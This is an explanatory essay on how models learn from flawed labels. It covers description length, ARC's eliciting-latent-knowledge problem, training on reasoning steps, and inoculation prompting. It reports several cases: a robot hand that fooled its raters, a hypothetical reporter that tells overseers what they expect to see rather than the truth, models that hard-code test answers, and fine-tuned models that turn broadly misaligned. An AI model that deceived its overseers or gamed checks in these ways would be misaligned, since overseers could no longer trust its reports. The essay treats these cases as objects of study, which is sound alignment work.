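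In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, AI agents developed a method of this kind. It estimates the weak labeler's error rates from the labels and the strong model's own predictions. On a dataset of chatbot preferences, it recovered 78% of the gap. The agents' best method recovered 97%, and the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand recovered 23%. However, the agents could check their score on the test set as often as they liked, which makes it easier to find a method that suits that test set. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-rate method on a larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect the strong model's initial predictions were too weak to correct the labels.

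### What the learner can see of a labeler's errors

With enough examples, a learner can learn how often each label occurs for each kind of input it can recognize. It can learn that the labels for one kind of clause are less consistent than the rest, or that they follow a different rule, if that rule is simple enough to learn. But the labels do not show which of them are wrong. If 30% of the contracts with a certain clause are labeled "faulty", the lawyers who labeled them may be wrong 30% of the time, or 30% of those contracts may have a fault that the learner cannot detect. The training data would look the same in both cases. Where most labels for some kind of input are wrong, only the learner's prior, including what it knows from pretraining, can favor the right answer.

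Whether label errors look random can also depend on what else the dataset contains. In the pooled dataset, a learner that sees only contracts and labels cannot predict which 10% of labels are wrong. If the dataset also lists the lawyer who labeled each contract, the learner can predict every error, and so fit every label, by learning each lawyer's blind spot.

Developers often check labels by having people label some inputs twice. Two different lawyers from the firm would disagree on 20% of contracts, because there is a 2 in 10 chance that one of them has the relevant blind spot. If the single lawyer labels a contract twice, the two labels always agree. The single lawyer's labels therefore look perfect on this check, although they contain as many errors as the pooled labels and the model is more likely to learn those errors.

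## Whether the labels follow a rule simple enough to learn

The single lawyer's 200 errors follow a simple rule, because she mislabels every contract with a certain kind of clause. No such rule describes the pooled lawyers' errors unless the dataset names the lawyers, so reproducing those labels exactly would require listing each mislabeled contract.

*Compressibility* is how short a description can reproduce the labels, given the inputs. One form of description is a rule plus a list of the inputs on which the rule gives a different label. Its *description length* is the total number of bits:

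length = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

A learner that favors short descriptions settles on the rule with the shortest total description. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 defined a prior over computer programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) explains that a program's probability in this prior falls exponentially with its length. If each extra bit halves the probability, a program 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely.

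### Listing the errors or describing the labeler

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 contracts, each labeled "faulty" or "sound", and 500 of the labels are wrong. The intended rule judges every contract correctly, so it needs a list of 500 exceptions to reproduce the labels. Because there are only two possible labels, the list only has to identify the mislabeled contracts. There are about 2^4,536 ways to choose 500 contracts from 100,000, so the list takes about 4,500 bits, or 9 bits per exception. If only 50 labels are wrong, it takes about 620 bits.

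A description of the labeler that accounts for its errors doesn't need to list them. Suppose it consists of the intended rule plus 2,000 bits on how the labeler goes wrong. With 500 errors, this is about 2,500 bits shorter than the intended rule plus a list of errors. With only 50 errors that still take 2,000 bits to explain, it is about 1,400 bits longer. Modeling the labeler therefore has less of an advantage when the labeler is more accurate.

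More data has the opposite effect. At an error rate of 0.5%, the list grows by about 0.045 bits per label, while the description of the labeler stays at 2,000 bits. The description is therefore shorter once there are more than about 44,000 labels. At 0.05%, this takes about 320,000 labels, and if there are no errors, it never happens.

A learner can also describe some of the errors with a rule and list the rest. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors come from one habit, such as overlooking contradictions between clauses that are far apart, and the habit takes 100 bits to describe. If the other 200 errors follow no pattern, describing the habit and listing those 200 takes about 2,200 bits, less than half as many as listing all 500.

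Written answers reveal more about the labeler than a yes or no does. In the comments under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post by Christiano, one reader points out that a correct answer can have many wordings and the model has to pick the one the person would use. If every answer had four equally good wordings and the labeler's choice among them were predictable, knowing the labeler would save 2 bits per answer, or 200,000 bits over the whole dataset, far more than the 4,500 bits for the errors. This doesn't settle which rule the model would learn, because it could learn the person's style and still judge the contract for itself. But the saving favors learning a model of the person even when every answer is right. Christiano suggested that training should stop using imitation and penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative.

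### How far neural networks favor short descriptions

These calculations assume an idealized learner that compares every possible description. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps and never counts bits.

Neural networks seem to lean towards simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies of networks with randomly drawn weights, most of which compute functions of a characteristic complexity, often a low one. It cites Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that the probability that a random network computes a given function can fall roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises, much as in Solomonoff's prior. They also found that setting up the networks in a "chaotic" regime weakens this preference and makes them generalise worse. These results describe random networks, so they are more direct evidence about the learner before training than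 about the functions gradient descent finds.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the standard practice of keeping weights small during training already acts as a very strong prior for simple programs. This would apply to a real model only if its training gets close to the smallest weights that fit the data.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of such explanations, is more sceptical. Classical learning theory includes proofs that simplicity helps generalization, but the simplicity is that of a whole class of models. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. The survey also mentions work that traces the preference to ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, and finds that the preference suits images but not tables of data.

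So nobody can say how many bits a particular language model needs to encode the lawyer's blind spot. The calculation still gives reason to expect regular errors to be easier to learn than irregular ones, and frequent errors to affect the model more than rare ones.

### Regular errors and the robot hand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that a powerful learner will pick up its raters' errors. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors that can be described compactly. He concludes that the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors, so a system that learns the ratings perfectly learns something other than what the raters wanted. He regards this as a fact about the ratings that holds for any learning algorithm.

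The simulated robot hand from 2017, which learned to hover between the camera and the ball, fits his claim well. The raters' errors follow a very short rule, "approve if the hand seems to hold the ball in the picture". The intended rule, "approve if the hand holds the ball", would need an exception for every clip that fooled a rater. A second camera would have changed the ratings by exposing the trick, so the case is not evidence against the screening-off argument.

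One reply to Yudkowsky is that a labeler's psychology may be harder to learn than a few exceptions. What a lawyer overlooks may depend on her education, how tired she is and what she read just before. If describing this takes 50,000 bits, the correct rule with a list of 500 exceptions is much shorter. The reply is strongest when errors are few and have many different causes, and weak when one habit causes most of them. It doesn't apply to the robot hand, where the rule depends only on the picture.

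A learner that starts out with some knowledge of the psychology also has less of it left to learn. As Wentworth argued, a pretrained language model has already learned how people can be fooled.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Even when the labels contain no errors, a model of the labeler can be simpler to learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, can read the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label the answers in situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened.

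At least two reporters fit all of these labels. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a perfect fake. The predictor has to represent the theft somehow to forecast the fake picture, so the direct translator answers "no". The human simulator answers "yes", because a person watching the video would think the diamond was still there. This is Christiano's older distinction between judging the input and predicting the labeler, applied to facts that the model represents but the labeler doesn't know.

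A penalty on complexity may favor the human simulator over the direct translator, even though the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason. The dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more detailed, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. People who live in such a world see only objects, each made of many cells. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The length of the rules that people use for the objects grows more slowly, so the human simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

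Another approach is to make the labeling process harder to simulate. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would get some of these labels wrong, but one that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. So Christiano and colleagues consider giving the operator AI assistants, trained with debate or iterated amplification, that discover things no unaided person knows. The operator can then use tricks that would fool even the more thorough onlooker.

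Their counterexample is a reporter that makes the best possible inferences from everything the person and the assistants could understand together. Gradient descent may teach the predictor facts that the assistants could discover and explain only with far more computation than the developer has. This reporter would also miss a theft that exploits such a fact, and no label would penalize the mistake, because nobody could recognize the theft in order to label it.

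Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, so the counterexample does not show that the failure is likely. In practice they would still push debate and amplification as far as possible, and they think this has a good chance of catching many bad reporters. They also see some promise in penalizing computation time, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to reason through the scene again. They could not rule out that a dataset with hard enough problems would give the direct translator the advantage.

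In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some entrants wanted to penalise any reporter whose internal workings help another model predict people. ARC replied that training could find a scrambled human simulator, which no other model can use. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if the original was much simpler and faster than the direct translator, the scrambled version may still be simpler and faster than the translator.

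### Christiano's honest-answers proposal

Before the ARC report, Christiano had tried to work out how many extra bits it takes to answer honestly. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* supposes, with made-up figures, that a model of the world takes a trillion bits. Translating from it into natural language takes another 10,000, but predicting what a person would say takes only 1,000, because the world model already contains people who speak the language. A learner that favors short descriptions will therefore predict what a person would say.

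Christiano proposed offsetting the bits needed to describe the translation by using it to help specify the world model. The model has one output for honest answers and another for predicted human answers. Specifying half of the world model and both outputs first takes half a trillion plus 11,000 bits. The rest of the world model, including its people, must then make the two outputs agree on a set of trusted examples. If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people has them using language correctly, this condition reduces the bits needed for the rest by 10,000. The total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for predicting human answers alone.

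That is only a tie, and Christiano hoped to break it with a more complex labeling process. The simple process relies on a person, while the complex one also uses recordings, other people and AI assistants, and corrects some of the simple one's errors. A model that predicts the simple process gets the corrected labels wrong. Predicting the complex process avoids those mistakes, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, since a model cannot easily simulate assistants as large as itself. This gives the honest model a 1,000-bit advantage. In the comments, he calls amplification the only scalable way to add a meaningful amount of this complexity.

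He called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the details to last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a researcher who worked on the idea with him, found several ways to defeat it. For example, instead of requiring the outputs to agree, the learner could require the world model to predict the training data. This might save so many bits on the world model, including its account of language, that the agreement condition would no longer save enough to offset the bits needed for the translation.

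Checking agreement on all possible inputs, instead of only those in the dataset, might prevent this, but the check would have to exempt inputs that people could not understand. With a model of people who have "rocks for brains" and understand nothing, every input would be exempt. If such a model takes 100 bits to describe, the check saves at most about 100 bits, not the 10,000 needed to offset the translation. The follow-up calls this problem "basically fatal" to that version of the proposal.

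An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a related idea. A developer could specify a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and have the learner search the predictor for whatever matches them. This works only if the specification also rules out the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether any simple specification does.

### Hard-to-simulate labelers and identical labels

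If the labels of lawyers with AI assistants are copied into a lookup table, these bit counts stay the same for a given learner. The table still contains all the labels that correct an unaided lawyer's mistakes, and those labels count against a model of that lawyer.

The complexity of the labeling procedure limits how complex the labels can be. If a 3,000-bit program can do everything the labeler does, the labels have a description of at most 3,000 bits, however irregular they look. But a complicated procedure can still produce simple labels. For example, a long debate about each contract can produce labels that a five-line program would have matched, and a learner that favors short descriptions may then learn that program.

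Compressibility is therefore a property of the inputs and labels that affects the model through the learner's prior, not a separate channel. Yudkowsky is right that regular errors are a fact about the ratings, but whether a description of them is shorter than a list of exceptions also depends on the learner. If a network trained from scratch and a language model that has read thousands of legal disputes received the same 100,000 labels, perhaps only the language model would learn the lawyer's habits.

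## Training on the intermediate steps as well as the answer

A developer who stores the verdicts of a debate could also store the reasoning. Suppose one lawyer labels a contract "faulty" and another writes, "Clause 12 gives the buyer 30 days to pay and clause 40 gives 60, so the contract is faulty." If the developer trains the model to produce everything the lawyer wrote, the second lawyer's answer has about twenty more words to predict, and each adds to the loss and the gradient.

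*Intermediate steps* are the reasoning, subquestions or partial results that lead to a label. They include the subquestions in iterated amplification and the arguments in a debate, if the developer trains on them. Two procedures can then produce the same final answers but different datasets. In that case the third premise of the screening-off argument fails, so a difference between the models would not contradict the argument. The argument still applies to how the steps were produced. If the second lawyer decided on a hunch and made up the same reason afterwards, the text would be the same, and so would the model.

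### Parity on four bits

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 has three 1s, so its final label is 1. A labeler who keeps track while reading can also write down the parity after each bit:

| Position | Bit | Running parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last running parity is the final label, so this labeler gives the same answers as one who writes only the final label. The final label depends on all four bits, and knowing any three of them gives only an even chance of guessing it. But each running parity depends only on the previous one and the new bit, so there are four combinations to learn.

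The steps help even more if only some of the bits count and the learner does not know which. Suppose bits 1, 3 and 4 count and the input is 1, 1, 1, 1. The running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. The parity starts at 0 and changes at every position except the second, so the learner can tell from this one example that every bit except the second counts. From the final label alone, it could tell only that an odd number of the bits count, which leaves 8 of the 16 possible rules. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the candidates, so a learner with only final labels needs at least four examples.

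### Gradient descent on long parities

Wies, Levine and Shashua's *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) studies the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a string. The intermediate steps form a tree instead of a running total. The first steps are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next are the parities of two pairs combined, and so on up to the answer. For a 32-bit string with 16 relevant bits, the tree has 15 labels, including the answer.

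They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the task from these labels in a number of gradient updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. With labels for the final answer alone, the network does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

The task is difficult because the gradient depends very little on which bits count. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, and on random inputs the parities of any two choices are uncorrelated. At each update, the final labels affect the gradient only through their correlation with some function of the input determined by the current weights. Because the parities are uncorrelated, that function's squared correlations with all 601 million of them add up to at most 1, if the function and the labels are scaled to the same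 size. For a typical choice of bits, the correlation is therefore at most about 1/24,500. Detecting a signal that weak above the random variation in a sample would take roughly 600 million examples per update. With 64 bits, the limit on the correlation falls to less than one part in a billion.

A label for a pair of bits is much easier to learn, because 32 bits contain only 496 pairs, so the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1/22. With running parities, the learner only has to find out at each position whether the new bit counts toward the parity.

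During training, the network sees the correct earlier steps, but afterwards it has to use its own. Wies and colleagues showed that this does limited harm, because the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of the 15 labels has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT. It easily learned the 32-bit task when trained on the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. The impossibility result covers only gradient descent on the full gradient. Wies and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a sample of the data at each update, can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights.

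The difficulty also comes more from the learning method than from the labels. Each final label gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a program written for parities can usually find the relevant bits from slightly more than 32 random examples. But Wies and colleagues also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some tasks can't be learned from final answers by any efficient algorithm, whether or not it uses gradient descent. A network can learn these tasks if it sees enough intermediate steps, which in their construction are the outputs of the logic gates in a circuit that computes the answer.

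Training on intermediate steps requires someone who can supply them. In the parity task, the labeler must already know which bits count. A lawyer who recognises bad contracts from long experience may judge them perfectly without being able to write down comparable steps.

### How many examples the steps save

Learning theorists ask how many examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares this number for learning with and without the intermediate steps. In its model, a fixed rule takes a string of tokens and produces the next one. The labeler applies the rule *T* times, adding each new token to the string, and the last token is the answer. During training, the learner sees either all *T* new tokens or only the last. In both cases, it is scored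 only on the answer.

If the learner has to find the rule among a finite number *N* of candidates, then

(2/ε) × (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough in either case. For 32-bit parity with ε and δ both 1%, this comes to about 5,000 examples, with or without the steps. So 5,000 final labels contain enough information to learn the parity. What the steps save gradient descent is mostly the work of extracting it.

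In other cases, seeing the steps also reduces the number of examples a learner needs. That number depends on the *VC dimension* *d*, the largest number of inputs on which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of final answers a learner needs grows at most in proportion to *dT*, and that for some sets of rules it does grow that fast. With *d* = 10 and *T* = 100, there are cases where any learner with fewer than 500 final answers has at least an 80% chance of getting a quarter or more of new answers wrong. When the learner also sees the steps, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to *d* log *T*.

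The steps help because each is an example of the same rule, so a hundred chains of 100 steps show the rule applied 10,000 times. If each step used a different rule, the number of training examples needed would again grow in proportion to *T*. By this reasoning, a lawyer who checks every clause in the same way gives the model a better set of steps than one who does something different at each step.

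Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later proved, in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, that when training includes the steps, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the chain's length, *T*. Without the steps, it can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to *T*, depending on the set of rules. Including the steps can therefore reduce the number of examples by as much as a factor of *T* or not at all. The paper also proves that no single measure of complexity can predict in general when growth without the steps will be slower than proportional to *T*.

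Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, used a stricter standard that counts a chain as wrong if any step is wrong. Even so, the number of examples needed is at most of the same order as for learning a single step. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) looks for simple and efficient algorithms that need as few examples as possible.

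These results describe the worst case over all inputs and rules. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of step helps. Take the correct rule and a wrong one, and let *q* be the share of inputs on which both give the same steps and the same answer. The wrong rule goes undetected on *m* random examples with probability *q*^*m*. The *chain-of-thought information* is −ln *q* for the wrong rule that is hardest to detect, among all those that get more than a share ε of the answers wrong. If it equals *I*, then

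(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *I*

examples are enough for any learner that picks a rule matching every example in full.

Suppose there are a million candidate rules, δ is 1%, and the hardest bad rule to detect gives wrong answers on barely more than 1% of inputs. With answers alone, −ln *q* is about 0.01, and the formula gives about 1,800 examples. If that rule gets a step or the answer wrong on half of all inputs, and no other bad rule is harder to detect, then *I* is 0.69 and 27 examples are enough. Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure in simulations, including one with finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a string. A two-state automaton can compute running parity. The number of examples needed closely followed the predictions.

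Training on intermediate steps can reduce the number of examples needed to one if a step states the whole rule, but doesn't reduce it at all if the steps vary independently of how the answer is produced. The steps can't increase the number needed as long as some candidate rule reproduces both the steps and the answers. If no candidate does, they can do harm. Suppose some rule gets every answer right, but every rule gets at least one step wrong on every input. A learner that counts a chain as right only if it matches completely will then score all the rules equally badly, and would do better to ignore the steps.

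The theoretical results with the largest gains assume that the steps follow a rule the learner can represent, and a human labeler's steps may not. A lawyer's written reasons may leave out what she noticed first or depend on a conversation the model was never given. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that a theorem can have several valid proofs, whereas their framework allows only one correct output.

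### Rewarding the steps or the answer

A labeler can also grade steps that the model wrote. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer, and *process supervision* grades each step. Suppose a model works out 3 × 4 + 5 by writing "3 × 4 = 13" and then "13 + 5 = 17". Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right. Outcome supervision gives this solution full reward, while process supervision marks both steps wrong.

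This means measuring two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. *Reasoning error* here means the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported both for grade-school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the first large comparison of the two kinds of feedback.

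The two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer error, and outcome supervision needed less labeling. But Uesato and colleagues needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback, to get low reasoning error. Their best results were 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% reasoning error, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier system. Since these figures compare whole systems, they do not show how much of either improvement came from grading the steps.

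In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on step grades improved final answers as well. They collected about 800,000 human grades for individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on step grades and another on final answers, and used each to choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step grades picked a solution with the right answer for about 78% of problems, compared with about 72% for the model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, but step grades also did better in smaller experiments with better matched data. The main test scored only final answers, so it provides little evidence about errors in the reasoning.

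These two studies used different problems and models that are now old. Their results are compatible, because a reward model that detects bad steps is especially useful for choosing among many solutions when some look convincing. Neither study tests the screening-off argument, since grades for steps and grades for answers are different labels.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of *verifiers*, models that read a chain of *n* steps and judge whether it leads to the right answer. Guo claims that training a verifier on final outcomes takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as training it on step labels. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

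The proof does not support this. Let *T* now stand for the number of training examples and *c* for the complexity of the verifier. The theorem states that the error with step labels is at most

*cn* ln(*T*/*n*) / *T*

and that the error with outcome labels is at least

*cn* ln *T* / *T*

Both expressions contain the factor *n*, so dividing the second by the first cancels it. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, the ratio is about 1.35. The longer proof in the appendix uses a weaker bound for outcome labels, and its counts of examples then give no advantage to step labels. It still concludes that the advantage is *T*/log *T*, using the number of examples in place of the theorem's number of steps. The thesis does not contain a correct proof of the original claim, though one may exist.

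Guo also reports an experiment on competition mathematics, in which the verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels to reach an error rate of 15%. The chains averaged 14.3 steps, for which the formula predicts a factor of 5.4, or about 4.1 after correcting for wrong step labels. This is evidence that step labels help in that setting. But the comparison uses only one average length, so it doesn't show that the advantage grows with length, and a constant factor of five would fit just as well. Elsewhere the thesis describes the factor of 6.7 as measured, but it is only the formula's value for 20 steps.

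The measured factor is also based on the number of examples rather than the number of labels. An average chain needs 14.3 step labels but only one outcome label, so the process-supervised verifier was trained on about three times as many labels in total, despite having fewer examples. If people have to grade both, and grading a step takes as much work as grading an answer, outcome supervision requires less work here. Process supervision requires less if grading a step takes less than about a third of the work of grading an answer, which is plausible when judging the answer requires reading the whole solution.

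Guo also discusses a 2025 result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie on learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They found that outcome and process supervision are equivalent up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the recorded attempts cover the relevant situations well enough. For a 20-step task, a factor equal to the square of the number of steps would be 400, so the result does not rule out a large practical advantage for step labels.

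Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems often rewards only the final answer and leaves the model to find its own steps. Besides the puzzle with numbers in a cycle, Xue and colleagues analyse such a case in a simple transformer that must work out the coefficients of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. With more rounds of computation in training, the possible solutions move closer to ordinary gradient descent, which works for any such equation. Performance on unfamiliar problems improves even though the error on familiar ones was already zero. They also show that when a shortcut remains available, regularization (such as a penalty on large weights) can make the model rely on it less as the number of rounds increases.

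### Training on steps that do not fit the problem

If a model learns from correct steps because it follows them, steps copied from a different problem should be useless or harmful. Stechly and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Reasonless Intermediate Tokens* (2025). They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using records of the standard search algorithm A\* as the intermediate steps. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, a program can check every step a model writes.

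Models trained on correct records found more valid paths than models trained on paths alone, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached a correct path. Stechly and colleagues then replaced each maze's record with one from an unrelated maze but kept the correct path. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better, including on kinds of maze that were not in the training set.

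The mismatched steps carry no information about how the algorithm would solve the given maze, so the theory of Altabaa and colleagues gives no reason to expect them to help. But that theory concerns how many examples a learner needs to identify a rule, and a transformer also gains computing time from the steps. Each extra token it writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. It may use those passes for calculations that have little to do with the words it writes. It might also learn something about mazes in general from the mismatched steps. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

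The result is limited because the models were small and trained on one narrow kind of task, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about what reasons mean before fine-tuning starts. In the parity task, mismatched running parities would not show the learner which bits count, so the benefit found by Wies and colleagues would presumably disappear. Still, the maze experiment shows that better answers after training on steps are weak evidence that the model has adopted the labeler's method. To test for that, a developer needs a control with steps of the same length and style but the wrong content.

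Even correct intermediate steps may not determine which method a model learns. In the earlier example with two numbers per contract, every long contract in the training set had a bad clause and no short one did. Suppose the lawyer adds the step "this contract contains a contradiction" before each verdict of "faulty". A model that counts pages can predict that sentence as easily as the verdict. On a short contract with a bad clause, it may write that there is no contradiction and call the contract sound. The step would help more if it quoted the two contradictory clauses, because the model can't work out which clauses those are from the number of pages.

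Even if the model quotes the right clauses, its verdict may not depend on them. The training loss rewards the model for predicting each part of the text, and the model can predict the verdict directly from the contract if that is easier. A developer can test for this by changing a step and letting the model continue. In the four-bit example, the running parities were 1, 1, 0, 1. If someone changes the second parity to 0, a model that works from its written steps should continue with 1 and 0, and so give the wrong answer. A model that still answers 1 has probably computed the parity from the input bits without relying on the written steps, even though every step it wrote in training matched the labeler's.

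## What the model is told about where its labels came from

Suppose a developer adds the line "A panel debated this contract before reaching its verdict" to the top of every training contract. The verdicts stay the same, but the line is part of the input, so the dataset changes and the third premise of the screening-off argument fails.

The same information can reach the model earlier, through its starting weights. If a developer trains the model on articles about the debates before fine-tuning it on the contracts and verdicts alone, the second premise fails instead.

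A language model's general knowledge of how people produce labels is consistent with both premises. The model may well have learned in pretraining that contract reviewers work under time pressure and that AI companies train models on human ratings. This knowledge can affect what it learns from a verdict. But two developers who start from the same weights start with the same knowledge, so that knowledge cannot make their models differ if their training files are identical.

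The information also doesn't have to be true. If a tired lawyer's verdicts matched the panel's, adding the line about the panel to her verdicts would have exactly the same effect as adding it to the panel's.

### Requesting the unwanted behavior during training

Two separate papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, both published in October 2025 (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues), describe a method for training a model on data that show a bad habit along with a useful one. The developer leaves the answers unchanged, adds a request for the bad habit to the training prompts, and removes the request when the model is deployed.

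Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems so that every answer was in both Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. They then trained on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When a small Qwen model trained this way was tested with a new prompt asking it to be concise, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English and none were in Spanish with normal capitalisation. When the training prompt requested capitals instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The result depended somewhat on the test prompt. Without the request for concise answers, the share in capitalised English fell from 75% to 35%.

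A short calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the language of an answer is a single choice, and the untrained model picks Spanish 0.1% of the time unprompted and 95% of the time when told to. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient on the model's score for Spanish is the probability of Spanish minus 1. The gradient is −0.999 without the instruction and −0.05 with it, so the instruction makes the push towards Spanish about 20 times weaker. The push towards capitals is unchanged. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the prompt makes the habit less surprising, which leaves less for training to change.

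One experiment by Wichers and colleagues closely resembles the case of a labeler with a systematic error. They trained a model to predict restaurant ratings from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern. When the training prompt described the pattern in the training data, the best wording restored most of the accuracy lost because of that pattern. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse.

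Another experiment trained a model only on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four training prompts that asked for such programs, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Training with unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, gave much worse results, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

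The prompts that most strongly produced the bad behavior before training tended to work best, as expected from the calculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the prompts produced the behavior beforehand, so this way of choosing a prompt failed. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to endorse users' mistakes later, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The developer also has to know what the error is before writing the prompt, so the method can't be used on errors that nobody has noticed.

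The model may not need to be told anything. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted behavior, attached during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. Prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the extra weights, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw unenciphered French in training. The paper's comparisons across nine setups have wide margins of error, but the result suggests that an inoculation prompt may work more by making an answer likely in advance than by explaining it.

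### Insecure code for a class

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes that users had not asked for. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. As a control, Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. They found no such broad misbehavior in the models trained on these examples.

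The security holes are equally bad in both cases, but someone who slips one into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one for a lesson is being helpful. Tan and colleagues think the bad behavior spreads because the model picks up signs of malice in the training data and shifts its general character to match. In support, they found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some broad misbehavior. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misbehavior from both the unpopular tastes and the insecure code.

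Tan and colleagues report that models trained with the teaching requests still write insecure code about as often as those trained without them. Telling a model that its labels came from a hurried lawyer might therefore keep it from becoming careless in general, but not from repeating the lawyer's mistakes.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

The evidence from the teaching control is less clear than it seemed in 2025. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on the same teaching data, using prompts that included cues from the training requests. With these prompts, GPT-4.1 showed significant broad misbehavior. Tan and colleagues had already found a smaller effect, in which the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought out some misbehavior in the trained model but not in the original model.

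Inoculation prompts have the same weakness. Across three datasets, Dubiński and colleagues found that these prompts prevented misbehavior on standard tests, but the misbehavior returned under the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. For example, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You write secure code" to bring it back in models trained on insecure code. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had produced the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning.

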